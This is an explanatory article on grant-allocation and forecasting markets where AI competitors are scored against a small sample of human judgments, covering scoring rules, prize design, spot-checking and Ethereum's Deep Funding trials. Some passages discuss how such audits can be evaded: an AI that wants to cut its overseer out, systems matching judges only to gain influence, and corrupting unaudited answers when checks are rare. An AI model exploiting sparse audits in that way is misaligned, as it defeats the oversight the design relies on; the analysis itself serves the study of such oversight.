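# Markets of competing AI agents scored by human judges

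## What the design is and where it came from

A market of competing AI agents scored by human judges is a way to answer more questions than the people responsible have time to consider. AI systems answer all of the questions, people answer a few, and the two sets of answers are compared on those few to decide which AI answers to use for the rest. Developers around Ethereum, a public blockchain with its own currency, have used it since 2025 to divide grants among software projects. They like to explain it with the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade and time for only 100. Several AI graders each mark all 1,000. The teacher marks her 100, finds the grader whose marks are closest to hers, and uses that grader's marks for everyone.

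The 1,000 assignments are the question set. The AI graders are the competitors, though a competitor can also be a person working with an AI system. Each grader's full list of marks is its submission. The teacher is the judge, and the 100 assignments she marks are the sample. She needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns a submission and her own marks into a number, to tell which grader came closest. She also needs a reward rule, which turns scores into money or influence over the result, because otherwise nobody will bother to build a good grader. The final answer is the set of 1,000 marks that go out. In the story this is the winner's submission, but it can also be a weighted mix of several good submissions or a set of market prices.

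This works only if the competitors don't know which 100 assignments the teacher will mark, so they have to do a decent job on all 1,000. A grader that knew could put its whole effort into those 100 and guess at the other 900.

The teacher in the story marks her sample without looking at what the graders wrote, which is blind judging. Deep Funding, the Ethereum project that divides money among open-source software projects, also uses blind judging. Its judges answer questions such as whether project A or project B matters more to project C, and by how much, without seeing any submission. Under open judging, the judges see what the competitors offer and rate it or choose between them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an early case in *Of arguments and wagers* (2014). Two experts, Alice and Bob, disagree, and Judy, who knows much less than either, listens to both and decides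 whom she believes. Blind judging prevents competitors from misleading the judges, but it also prevents the judges from learning from them.

### Is judging easier than answering?

The design assumes that judging an answer takes less work than producing one. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder and the design's best-known advocate, compares this to sudoku, where a finished grid is quick to check even though the puzzle is hard to solve. If most questions are like that, AI systems can produce the answers and a few busy people can still control the outcome.

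The comparison with Sudoku fits some uses better than others. Anyone can check a finished grid against the rules, and two careful checkers will never disagree, but there is no such check for whether one software library matters more than another. A blind judge also works out her own answer instead of checking a finished one. She saves labour because she answers only a few questions, and each is small. Comparing two projects is far less work than giving consistent weights to several thousand.

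Open judging is closer to sudoku, because a competitor has already done the work and can show it. Christiano's example is an argument about the number of trees in North America. If Alice lies about the total, Bob can ask for separate figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico, then for the land on either side of the Mississippi, and so on until they disagree about a single hill, which Judy, the judge, can settle. This works if the original claim breaks up into pieces small enough for the judge, as a tree count does, though plenty of other claims may not.

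### Why not put one AI in charge

Even if AI systems are good enough to do the answering, Buterin objects to picking the best one and letting it decide. His objection rests on credible neutrality, an idea he had set out some years earlier in *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle* (Buterin, 2020). A mechanism, in the sense he borrows from game theory, is an algorithm plus incentives that turns what many people do into a decision. It is credibly neutral if anyone can easily see from its design alone that it doesn't discriminate for or against specific people. "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" passes this test (ETH is Ethereum's currency). A rule that gives Bob 1,000 coins because he has written a lot of code fails, even if Bob deserves them. The neutrality has to be visible because each participant wants to be sure that the others will keep taking part.

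The essay gives four rules for building such a mechanism:

- Don't write specific people or specific outcomes into it.
- Make the code open and its execution publicly verifiable.
- Keep it simple.
- Don't change it too often.

The last two need some explanation. A designer with fifty parameters that interact in complicated ways can probably find a setting that favours any given group, which is much harder to do with one or two parameters. Every revision also gives the designer a new chance to help friends and hurt enemies, with up-to-date knowledge of everyone's position.

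In *AI as the Engine, Humans as the Steering Wheel* (February 2025), Buterin held a large language model up against these rules and found that it fails all four. Training leaves a model with leanings about people and outcomes that nobody chose to write in. Its developer can publish the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but outsiders can't read off from them why it prefers one applicant to another. There are billions of those numbers. And the field moves so fast that whoever relies on a model will want to replace it within months. (A single known model is also a fixed target for people who write text meant to manipulate it.)

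His alternative is to keep the rules simple and fixed, and to let the AIs be players. He argues that ordinary markets already work this way, since property law is fairly dumb and the intelligence comes from the people who trade under it. "Whoever comes closest to the teacher's marks wins" is a short, public rule that names no particular player, so a better grader can enter and win without any change to the rule.

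This makes the design only partly neutral. The rule names nobody, but somebody has to choose the judges and write the questions, and the judges have their own views about particular people and projects. The design moves discretion from a model's weights to a panel that people can at least identify and argue with, which seems a real gain. Buterin conceded in 2020 that neutrality is never total and that a credibly neutral mechanism can still be terrible.

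### Betting on what a judge would decide

The design's oldest ancestor is a system of government that the economist Robin Hanson proposed in *Futarchy* (2000), in which people would "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it. To choose between policies A and B, the government would let people trade on what the measure will be if each is adopted, then adopt the policy with the higher price. Hanson made the full paper public in 2000 but says it was not formally published until 2013. The competing-AI design keeps futarchy's division of labour, with people setting the goal and using a market to work out how to reach it. However, futarchy settles bets with a statistic rather than a judge's decision.

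Hanson also proposed bets that a human verdict would settle. In *Intellectual Prestige Futures*, traders buy and sell claims on living scholars, and each claim pays out according to how historians in the distant future rate that scholar's work. The historians would evaluate only a random fraction of the scholars, perhaps one percent, and prices would serve as estimates for the rest. The long wait would help fund the evaluations, because a dollar invested at a 7% annual return grows to a million in 204 years.

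Christiano's worries about AI led him to the same structure. In the 2014 piece, Alice and Bob bet on Judy's verdict before she has heard anything. If they will both accept nearly the same odds, Judy takes those odds as her estimate and saves her time. If their odds stay far apart, she can bet against both of them at a guaranteed profit, and once that profit is enough to compensate her for her attention, she listens and decides. Christiano had in mind using this to hand decisions over to very intelligent machines.

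*Human in the counterfactual loop*, also by Christiano, drops the betting. Whenever an autonomous system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. It consults a person, who can take as long as necessary, only if the coin lands heads. Either way, it acts on its own prediction of what the person would say. Since the system can't foresee the coin flip, it has to predict an answer that a person might actually give. Christiano argued that with a strong predictor, every failure comes from either a wrong prediction or a mistake the human overseer would also have made. Christiano also acknowledged that a capable system that wanted to cut the human out would have as many opportunities as before.

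Buterin published his first full version of the design in November 2015. *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets You Might Not Have Thought About* (Buterin, 2015) describes a discussion site on which every upvote or downvote is a bet. Anyone who posts a comment must first stake money that it is good. For 99% of comments, the price only affects how prominently the site displays them. The other 1% go to a panel, which votes on their quality, and bettors win or lose according to how well they predicted the vote. This is already a staked market, a version of the design in which competitors buy and sell claims whose payout depends on the judges. Buterin also anticipated the AI competitors by suggesting a search engine into which anyone could "plug in" a ranking algorithm and profit only if it worked.

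### One trained model, or many competitors

A year later, Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, proposed a very similar design for online forums, but one that used a single machine-learning model. A trusted moderator would judge a limited number of comments, and the model would learn to predict the moderator's view of the others, mainly from users' votes. Within a week, the computer scientist Wei Dai noticed the overlap with Buterin's post. Dai (2016), in *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*, suggested combining the two designs. The trained model would set opening odds, people could bet against it when they thought it was wrong, and moderators would review the comments on which the model and the bettors disagreed most.

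Christiano's answer in the discussion shows that the two designs differ in who may enter and who gets paid, and much less in how anyone makes the predictions. Algorithms can take part in a prediction market like anyone else, so the trained model needs no privileged place in it, and the moderation proposal becomes a special case of Buterin's. When a company trains one model on human ratings, the company decides what the model learns from and how. In the competitive design, the judges' answers determine which systems are chosen and paid, and other people have built those systems by whatever method they liked. One of them may well be a model trained on earlier ratings.

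A commenter replied that an algorithm can't trade unless somebody puts up capital for it. That is true of staked markets, and the Ethereum organisers later ran prize contests alongside their markets, partly to lower that barrier.

Besides its role in prediction, money helps deter manipulation. Readers of Christiano's moderation post described an attack in which someone's fake accounts always vote in the same pattern on comments the moderator is sure to hide. The model learns that the pattern means "hide", and the attacker can then use it on any comment. Buterin's compulsory opening bet makes this expensive. Christiano agreed that the deposit solved the problem, but thought the market around it made no fundamental difference.

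### From spam to grants

Buterin returned to the idea in *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* (2018), where the judge is a moderator named Doug who has time to check less than 0.01% of posts. If Doug never looks at a post, everyone who bet on it gets their money back. Buterin preferred to have a DAO, an organisation that runs on blockchain rules and member votes, as the judge, because a single moderator could secretly bet on their own verdicts. Buterin recommended the scheme only for content that is unambiguously spam, scam or otherwise malicious. On more subjective matters, Buterin wrote, a vote ought to measure what the community thinks, whereas a market like this measures what people expect a moderator to think.

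In November 2024, Buterin's *From prediction markets to info finance* proposed a more ambitious discipline, which starts from a fact somebody wants to know and then designs a market to elicit it. Buterin called one branch of it distilled human judgment, after the practice of training a small language model to imitate a large one. A community that trusts a decision process but can't use it often opens a market on what that process would decide. It runs the real process perhaps 0.01% of the time and otherwise goes by the market price. Buterin credited the idea to Hanson. Small markets used to get poor prices or none, because no skilled analyst will study a question for a few hundred dollars of profit. AI had since lowered the cost of taking part, and using an AI system to study the question might be worthwhile for ten dollars.

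The same essay praises Polymarket, a betting site that did well on the 2024 US presidential election, but the new design settles bets differently. An election bet pays out on an event, regardless of who anyone thinks ought to have won. Most questions that one would put to a panel of judges have no such event to settle them. For example, no future event will show what share of a grant a software library deserved. Bets on these questions can only be settled by the judges' verdict, so competitors earn money by predicting that verdict correctly. Christiano had seen this at the start. The wager between the two experts depends on which of them Judy ends up agreeing with, whatever the truth about the minimum wage or the number of trees. If the judges share a mistake, the competitor that reproduces it most faithfully will earn the most.

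Deep Funding applied the design to open-source grants, which are much more subjective to judge than spam. In spring 2025 Devansh Mehta, who leads the Ethereum Foundation's work on AI and public goods, also presented it to the AI safety community as a contribution to alignment, the problem of building powerful AI systems that do what their operators want. Mehta contrasts two companies. One has a single AI trained on its executives' data, and employees who want a raise or a budget have to hope it approves. The other lets any team or outsider enter a model. Every model answers every decision the executives face, and the executives make some of those decisions themselves. The models that best match the executives' choices guide the remaining decisions, so only systems that predict their operators well get any power.

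Mehta ties this to Christiano's definition of alignment, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The fit is loose because the definition concerns what a system is trying to do, while a score on a sample measures how closely its answers match the human's. A system with quite different aims would have the same reason to match those answers as long as the score brought it influence. A trial can test the narrower claim that systems which predict their operators badly should lose influence.

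## How a submission is scored and the reward divided

The scoring rule and the reward rule determine whether a system loses influence when it predicts its judges badly. Good scoring rules have existed since the 1950s, when meteorologists wanted a fair way to grade weather forecasts. Reward rules cause most of the problems, because a competitor that would answer honestly if its reward rose with its score may prefer a different answer if only the best score wins a prize.

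### Squared error and honest answers

Suppose a judge is about to rate a project from 0 to 10, and a competitor thinks 4 and 8 are equally likely. If the penalty is the squared error, the competitor should submit 6. It will then be off by 2 in either case, for a penalty of 4. If it submitted 8, the penalty would be equally likely to be 0 or 16, for an average of 8.

The same reasoning works for any belief. Call the judge's answer X, the competitor's expectation of that answer m, and its report r. The miss, r − X, is the sum of (r − m) and (m − X). Square it and average over everything the competitor thinks the judge might say. The cross term disappears, because m − X averages zero, and this leaves:

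expected penalty = (r − m)² + variance of X

The variance measures how unsure the competitor is about the judge and does not depend on what the competitor reports. The other term is zero if the competitor reports m and positive otherwise.

This makes squared error a strictly proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if a competitor gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) states the definition for yes-or-no events, where the belief is a probability and the outcome is 1 or 0. Its main example is the quadratic score, 1 − (r − X)², where r is the reported probability and X is the outcome. This is squared error subtracted from 1, so higher scores are better. Scoring rules where higher is better and ones where lower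 is better are both common, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

Absolute error, unlike squared error, can reward a competitor for overstating its confidence. Suppose a competitor thinks a judge will say yes with probability 0.7. If it reports r, its expected absolute error is 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, or 0.7 − 0.4r, which is smallest at r = 1, so it should claim to be certain. Reporting the median of a belief minimises expected absolute error, while reporting the mean minimises expected squared error, so the organisers have to decide which they want.

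Two proper scoring rules for the same quantity can disagree about which forecaster did better. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.7 and two forecasters who say 0.9 and 0.51. The quadratic score favours the second forecaster, while the spherical score favours the first.

### Honest about what the judges will say

Under these rules, a competitor's honest report is its prediction of the judge's answer, including any bias it knows the judges share. Suppose a project deserves 10% of a grant, but judges tend to overrate famous projects and will give it 15% on average. The expected penalty for submitting 15 is the variance of the judges' answers, and submitting 10 adds 25 to that.

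Deep Funding's designers accept that the market price will include the judges' bias. In their notation, a project has a true value w, and the judges' estimate averages w + b, where b is their bias. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta write in *Deep Funding* that a perfectly informed trader would push the market price to w + b. Random error is less of a problem. Nobody can predict which way a tired judge will err, so the best submission averages these errors out, and the final answer can be less noisy than the judgments behind it.

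To deal with the bias, Yeung and colleagues suggest choosing the judges late or hiding their identities while trading is open. If nobody knows b, traders should settle near w. That seems right for the quirks of particular judges, but secrecy can't do much about a bias that any likely panel would have, such as a preference for projects they have heard of. Competitors can guess at that bias without knowing who the judges are, and they can measure it from the published judgments of earlier rounds.

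### Scoring a ratio

Deep Funding's judges don't rate projects from 0 to 10 but compare them in pairs. A submission, on the other hand, does give every project a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The contest's scoring rule compares the two. If a judge says that project B is worth c times project A, and a submission gives them weights x_B and x_A, the penalty for that pair is:

(log x_B − log x_A − log c)²

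The submission's score is the average penalty over the judged pairs, and the lowest average is best.

For example, suppose the judge says B deserves 4 times as much as A, and a submission gives A a weight of 0.02 and B a weight of 0.04. Its ratio is 2, which is too low by a factor of 2, so the penalty is (ln 2)², about 0.48. A submission with a ratio of 8 is too high by the same factor and gets the same penalty. Only the ratio matters, so weights of 0.2 and 0.4 would score the same on this pair. Without the logarithms, a ratio of 8 would be off by 4 and a ratio of 2 would be off by 2, and swapping the names A and B would change the penalties.

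The proof for squared error also works with the logarithm of the judge's ratio in place of X. A competitor should therefore report the average of the logarithms it expects, which corresponds to the geometric mean of the ratios. If one judge gives a ratio of 1 and another gives 16, the best submission is 4. It is off by a factor of 4 for each judge, so each squared error in the logarithm is 1.92 and the total is 3.84. Submitting the ordinary average, 8.5, would give a total of 4.98.

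Opposing judgments cancel out. If one judge says B is worth 5 times A and another says A is worth 5 times B, the best fit is that they are equal. Allan Niemerg, who later built Deep Funding's judging software, found that the median ratio judges gave in the first trial was 5, while the weights that best fitted all their answers implied a median ratio of only 1.8. Niemerg concluded, in *Lessons from Building Verdict*, that judges overstate differences roughly threefold. Judges may well exaggerate, but disagreement alone would produce part of that gap. If 60% of judges say B is worth 5 times A and 40% say the reverse, the best-fitting ratio is about 1.4, even if nobody has exaggerated.

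A submission also has to fit all the pairs with one set of weights, so it can't adopt the geometric mean for each pair. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, a forum thread where competitors described their methods, an entrant called duemelin ignored all outside data and used a standard optimiser to search for the 45 weights that best fitted 374 published comparisons. The fit's average penalty was 4.22, whose square root corresponds to missing a judge's ratio by a factor of nearly 8. So even the lowest achievable penalty in this contest is high, and the competitors compete over small differences above it.

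### One judge who says 999

Squaring penalizes large misses heavily. In the first trial, one judge rated Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. A submission that gives the two equal weights gets a penalty of (ln 999)², about 47.7, for that one pair, about the same as for being wrong by a factor of 2 on 99 pairs. *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports that this judgment, reconciled with all the others, left Solidity with roughly 25% of all the funding. The software didn't show judges the effect of their answers, so nobody knows whether this judge intended that result.

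David Gasquez, in the same thread as duemelin, tested how far the weights depend on individual judges by removing each judge's comparisons in turn from the 407 published and recomputing the weights. Removing one judge, who had made only 17 comparisons, changed the weights by 33.5% on average. Removing the next most influential judge, who had made 23, changed them by 5.5%.

Huber loss is the usual way to limit the influence of outliers. It grows with the square of small errors and linearly for large ones, as JMP's *Statistical Details for the Robust Fit* (2025) describes. For an error e and a threshold d, the penalty is e²/2 when |e| is at most d and d(|e| − d/2) when it is larger.

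Suppose ten judges compare the same pair, and nine of them say 2 while the tenth says 999. The best submission is 3.7 under squared log error and 2.2 under Huber loss with a threshold of 1. If the tenth judge had said 9,990 instead, the squared-error answer would rise to 4.7, but the Huber answer would stay the same because a judgment already past the threshold has no more effect when it becomes more extreme.

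Since Huber loss sits between squared and absolute error, it also changes what a competitor should aim for. Suppose a competitor expects three judges to say 1, 1 and 16:

| Penalty on the log-ratio | Best submission |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 2.5 |
| Huber loss, threshold 1 | 1.6 |
| Absolute error | 1 |

Deep Funding has used more than one loss function. In 2025 the prize contest used squared log error, while a parallel market used Huber loss. The next round was part of Gitcoin Grants 24 (GG24), which funds open-source software. Entrants in the thread *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* say that the weights of 98 main projects were scored with Huber loss, and another entry there says that absolute error was used for the software those projects depend on. An entrant may therefore need different submissions in different parts of the programme, even with the same beliefs about the judges.

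In notes on Deep Funding, Gasquez lists the formula among the open problems, says it has a very large effect on what both competitors and projects receive, and asks for a clearer process for choosing it. Huber loss can also produce large weights. In the pilot that used it, the repository of Ethereum's formal improvement proposals got 30%, which judges found unreasonable.

Somebody also has to set the threshold, and Buterin's rules for credible neutrality warn against such parameters. Gasquez (2025), in *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals*, wants a formula that has nothing to tune, resists outliers and doesn't turn a split jury into a lopsided result. Gasquez tentatively suggests dropping the ratio and scoring only which project the judge preferred, using the quadratic or logarithmic score. That would stop the judge who said 999 from distorting the result, but it would also lose the difference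 between a narrow preference and an overwhelming one. A project that every judge slightly preferred to another could end up with nearly all of the two projects' combined weight.

### Prizes for the best score

If the organisers pay each competitor in proportion to its score, a proper scoring rule gives it an incentive to report its true beliefs. Few organisers do this, since one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is easier to administer. But when only the winner is paid, a higher expected score is useful to a competitor only if it improves its chance of coming first.

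Witkowski and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasters and one event. The first believes the event has a probability of 0.8, and the second believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks her chance of winning the prize is 0.2. If she instead reports slightly more than 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which raises her estimated chance to 0.8. Reporting 0.95, for example, lowers her expected quadratic score only from 0.84 to about 0.82.

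A forecaster who reports the true probability can even be certain to lose. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice says 0.5, Bob says 0.9 and Charlie says 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice always loses, although she is by far the best forecaster. She would have an even chance of winning if she reported 0 or 1 instead.

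The same thing happens with ratings. Suppose three competitors all know that a judge's rating is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three honestly report 0.5, each has a one in three chance of winning. A competitor that reports slightly less than 0.5 instead beats the other two whenever the rating falls below its report, which is almost half the time.

Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Landgraf told the site afterwards that the method was to model the games, model what the other entrants would submit, and then search for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. Strategies like this hurt the organisers because the winning forecasts aren't anyone's honest opinion and because entrants spend time studying each other instead of the question.

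Extreme reports aren't always the best strategy, though. A competitor who expects to be ahead would rather avoid surprises and may stay close to its rivals, so its report still depends on them. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) examines this behaviour.

### Drawing lots

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic way of picking the winner can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy. A competitor can report any of infinitely many numbers, but the contest has only as many outcomes as entrants, so many different reports must lead to the same result. Their mechanism, ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting), therefore adds chance. Each of the n competitors starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, which the organisers then adjust by 1/n times the difference between the competitor's score and the average score of the others.

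If the event happens, Alice, Bob and Charlie get quadratic scores of 0.75, 0.99 and 0.19, and their chances of winning are about 39%, 51% and 11%. If it doesn't happen, Bob and Charlie swap scores and chances. Averaged over both outcomes, Alice has a 39% chance and the other two have 31% each. If Alice reported 1 instead of 0.5, her average chance would fall to 30%.

A competitor has an incentive to report honestly because its report affects only its own score, and its chance of winning rises linearly with that score. The other competitors' scores also affect its chance, but it can't influence them. The chances always add up to 1, so one prize is enough.

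The drawback is that luck still matters a lot. With n competitors, no one's chance of winning a single lottery can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 has at most a 2% chance. The multi-question version holds a lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of questions grows.

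That can take very many questions. With 100 competitors and a tolerance of 0.1 in accuracy, the original analysis required about a million. Frongillo and colleagues tightened the estimate and proposed another method, which draws the winner with probability proportional to exp(η × total score). If η is large, the top scorer almost always wins and the old incentives return. If η is small, a competitor's chance of winning rises almost linearly with its score on any one question, and any report further than 4η from the competitor's true belief is a mistake whatever its rivals do.

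In theory this solves the problem, and the number of questions still grows with the logarithm of the number of competitors, as it would if everyone were honest. However, the constants are large. For 100 competitors, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% risk of picking someone worse than that, the formulas guarantee success with about 1,500 questions if everyone is honest and the top score wins, 166,000 under the new method, and 444,000 under ELF. A real contest may need far fewer. Deep Funding's first trial collected 611 judgments, according to *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), which is below even the lowest of these figures.

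Its questions also fit the theory poorly. The judged pairs overlap, so they aren't independent. ELF needs scores within fixed limits, but the squared log-ratio has no upper limit unless the organisers cap the ratios that judges and competitors may state.

Both methods also have the weakness that they treat each entry as a separate competitor, which matters more when the competitors are cheap AI systems. If two equally good competitors take part in ELF, each has a 1/2 chance of winning. If one of them enters the same submission twice, each of the three entries has a 1/3 chance, so that competitor's chance rises to 2/3. Simple winner-takes-all resists exact copies better but encourages variety for its own sake. In the example above, Alice could enter 0 under one name and 1 under another and be certain of the prize. Yeung and colleagues report that prize contests gave Deep Funding's entrants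 the same reason to submit several models and collect on whichever turned out accurate.

### Paying for a share of the best mixture

Buterin's rule for Deep Funding deals with copies by paying each submission for what it adds to the others. The organisers look for the weighted mixture of submissions that comes closest to the judges' answers. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and each competitor's weight is its share of the reward. The mixture can also serve as the final answer.

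In an example with three ratings out of 10, competitor P submits 0, 10 and 5, competitor Q submits 10, 0 and 6, and the judges give 8, 2 and 6. The total squared error is 129 for P alone and 8 for Q alone. The best mixture gives P a coefficient of 0.199 and Q a coefficient of 0.801, which produces ratings of 8.01, 1.99 and 5.80 and reduces the total squared error to about 0.04. Q earns 80% of the reward because its ratings are mostly right. P's first two ratings are far from the judges', but it still earns 20% because Q's are too extreme and mixing in P's brings them closer to the judges' ratings.

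If Q also enters an exact copy of its submission under another name, the two entries' coefficients affect the mixture only through their sum, and the best sum is still 0.801. However the organisers divide that sum, Q's two entries together earn what its single entry earned before, and P still gets 0.199.

A copy submitted by somebody else, however, could take some of Q's 0.801, which is a reason to keep submissions secret until the deadline. The organisers of Deep Funding's 2025 contest, which had a $30,000 prize pool, required a written explanation from anyone who wanted a prize, but accepted it after submissions had closed so that rivals couldn't copy the method.

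The protection covers only exact copies. Suppose Q's second entry is 7, 3 and 6. Mixing one part of Q's first submission with two parts of its second gives exactly 8, 2 and 6, and P gets nothing. Q couldn't have known those numbers in advance, but a competitor can enter many variants and rely on the mixture to select the useful ones.

A more basic problem is that the rule can reduce a competitor's reward for overstating but not for understating. Suppose there is one question and one rival, the rival reports 0, and the judges say 10. A competitor who reports 10 takes the whole reward, since the best mixture is its report alone. A competitor who reports 5 also takes the whole reward, because no mixture of 0 and 5 gets closer to 10 than 5 does. One who reports 20 takes only half, because equal parts of 0 and 20 make 10.

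If the competitor is unsure, it does better by being dishonest. Suppose it thinks the judges are equally likely to say 5 or 15. Its honest report is its expectation, 10. That earns half the reward if they say 5 and all of it if they say 15, or 75% on average. Reporting 5 earns the full reward in both cases. So the mixture reward isn't proper, even though the squared error inside it is. It draws reports towards the rival's, whereas prizes for the top score often push them away. It also makes the final answer worse, because if the judges say 15, the mixture can get no closer than 5.

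Understating is mainly a risk when there are few good competitors. If a third competitor reports 10 and the judges also say 10, it takes the whole reward, and the one that reported 5 gets nothing.

### When submissions outnumber judgments

Every submission gives the mixture one more coefficient to adjust. With a single judged question and submissions of 0 and 10, some mixture will match any rating the judge can give. Once there are more submissions than judgments, the mixture can often match every judgment exactly, as long as the judges' answers lie within the range that the submissions span. Such a fit is no evidence about the unjudged questions. The coefficients depend on how the submissions happened to line up with the sample, so competitors get paid for overfitting.

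Picking a single winner has the same weakness. If the sample is ten yes-or-no questions and 1,024 competitors answer by flipping coins, on average one of them will get all ten right.

The 2025 contest shows how easily this happens with a few hundred judgments. Gasquez found that anyone could have reached the top three by choosing weights to minimise the penalty on the published comparisons, an approach that Gasquez says doesn't generalise at all. Such a fit has no information about a project that no judge has compared with anything. In the same thread as duemelin's entry, a team from Bhutan that joined with five hours left says it went straight to first place on the leaderboard with a fit of this kind, which also used the public test data. Another entrant trained a neural network on the comparisons and made the provisional top ten, but scored no points on the hidden final set.

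The standard protection is to keep some judgments hidden until the end. Deep Funding planned to divide each judge's comparisons equally between published training data, a test set behind the public leaderboard, and a private set for the final ranking. Competitors can still learn about the test set by repeatedly changing a submission and watching its public score. One GG24 entrant scored the 98 projects by hand, then started with nearly equal weights and made them steadily more unequal. Every step improved the leaderboard score, until Solidity alone had about 37% of the weight. Tuning one number this way is fairly harmless and may reveal something true about the judges, but with hundreds of attempts or accounts, the method mostly fits the submission to the test set.

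With so few judgments, scoring only on hidden ones leaves little data to score with. Gasquez argues that a score should use every comparison the judges made, not just a private subset. This makes sense for comparing weights whose makers never saw the comparisons. Gasquez's own contest entry nearly met that condition. Nine language models compared the projects with each other 612 times, and the resulting weights led the public leaderboard for most of the contest without using any of the judges' data. However, comparisons that competitors have trained on can no longer be used to test them.

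## Which questions the humans judge

Organisers have only a few hundred human judgments, so they must choose which questions the humans judge. The simplest rule is to wait until the submissions are in and then draw questions at random, with every question equally likely. Because the list doesn't exist until then, nobody can leak it beforehand.

Suppose there are N questions and the judges answer m of them. Each question has a chance of m/N of landing in the sample, so for any submission:

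expected total score on the sample = (m/N) × total score on all N questions

The factor m/N is the same for every question and doesn't depend on what the competitor submits, so the submission with the best expected score on the whole set also has the best expected score on the sample. This holds even if some questions are harder than others or related to each other, but it assumes the reward is proportional to the score. A single prize for the top score distorts answers however the organisers draw the sample.

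The expected reward for effort on any one question does shrink. In the teacher's class, m/N is 1/10, because she marks only 100 of the 1,000 assignments. Suppose an AI grader can skim an assignment or spend 2 cents more on computing to read it closely. Close reading is worthwhile only if it earns at least 20 cents extra on each assignment she marks. This doesn't cost the teacher more overall, since 20 cents on each of 100 assignments is the same $20 as 2 cents on each of 1,000, but it makes the grader's income depend more on luck.

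This dilution matters less for AI competitors than it might seem, because much of their effort goes into a general method. A better model or prompt improves all the answers at once, and the whole improvement shows up in the average score on the sample. The dilution does matter when a question needs its own research, such as reading the code of an obscure library. With a million questions and 100 judgments, a competitor would have to earn 10,000 times the cost of that research when the question is judged, just to break even. Competitors will probably polish their general method and neglect questions that need individual research.

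### Spot checks in the classroom

Peer grading, in which students grade each other's work and a teaching assistant regrades some of it, raises the same problem of effort. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, worked out how often the assistant has to check. A student can read an essay properly, which takes effort, or glance at its length and grammar for free. If the assistant checks the grade, the student's reward depends on how well the two agree. Otherwise the student gets a flat reward, whatever the grade. Careful, honest grading is the student's best choice if:

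check probability × extra reward that careful reading earns when checked ≥ cost of careful reading

For example, suppose a student will make the effort to read only if it earns at least 1 extra point on average. If a careful grade earns 8 points on average when the assistant checks it, and a grade based on a glance earns 3, the assistant has to check at least one grade in five. A student's reward doesn't depend on what other students do, so students don't have to guess whether others are making an effort. The same researchers had already used this kind of system for three years in a large class and found that it worked well.

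Because the flat reward looks wasteful, much research has tried to replace it with peer prediction, which pays students according to how their grades compare with other students' grades. Gao and colleagues proved that adding any of the general-purpose peer-prediction methods they knew of still requires the assistant to make at least as many checks as the flat reward does. Students can also agree with each other by only glancing at the work. Once everyone does that, a student who reads carefully loses the reward for agreement, and the checks have to make up for this loss as well as for the effort. AI competitors built on the same few models are likely to give similar quick answers too, so paying them to agree on unjudged questions looks like a bad idea.

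How spot-checking compares with peer prediction depends on the measure used. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, noted that researchers had used at least three measures and reached contradictory conclusions. They showed that two of the measures are the same in certain contexts and explained why the third differs.

The assistant can also save work by checking some grades more often than others. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) studies a version with two possible grades, in which students earn a reward only when the assistant checks their grade and agrees with it. In one example, 80% of assignments are good, students and assistants judge correctly 90% of the time, and the reward is 25 times the cost of effort. A lazy student who calls every assignment good will match the assistant 74% of the time. If the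 assistant checks all grades at the same rate, it has to check half of them. It does better to check about 10% of "good" grades and 29% of "poor" ones, so that students gain by finding a poor assignment and saying so. With three students per assignment, this reduces the assistant's workload from 0.5 to 0.18 checks per assignment.

Honesty can still be the best policy when the check rate depends on the answer. However, the calculation depends on how common good assignments are and how reliable the graders are, and the people running a new funding programme would have to guess both.

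### Corrupt answers and rare disasters

Laziness is easier to deter than corruption, because someone outside the market may pay for a corrupt answer. If the judges answer 100 out of a million questions, each question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being judged. A competitor that gains g by corrupting one answer would then expect to lose more than it gains only if the penalty is above 10,000g.

Becker's 1968 economics of crime uses the same calculation. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI systems that answer questions. In the paper's model, a system answers properly if its gain from a bad answer is less than the chance of an audit multiplied by the gap between the reward for a good answer and the punishment for a bad one.

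Corrupting many answers raises the risk surprisingly slowly:

| Corrupted answers | Chance that the judges see none of them | Penalty needed if one detection triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 10,000g |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10,500g |
| 10,000 | 37% | 15,800g |
| 30,000 | 5% | 31,500g |

A competitor can't lose more than it has at stake. If the worst penalty is losing a $30,000 prize it was sure to win, the threat deters it from corrupting a single answer only if the bribe is below $3. Organisers can demand deposits, but deposits large enough to deter corruption would keep out most of the small teams and cheap AI systems that the design is supposed to attract.

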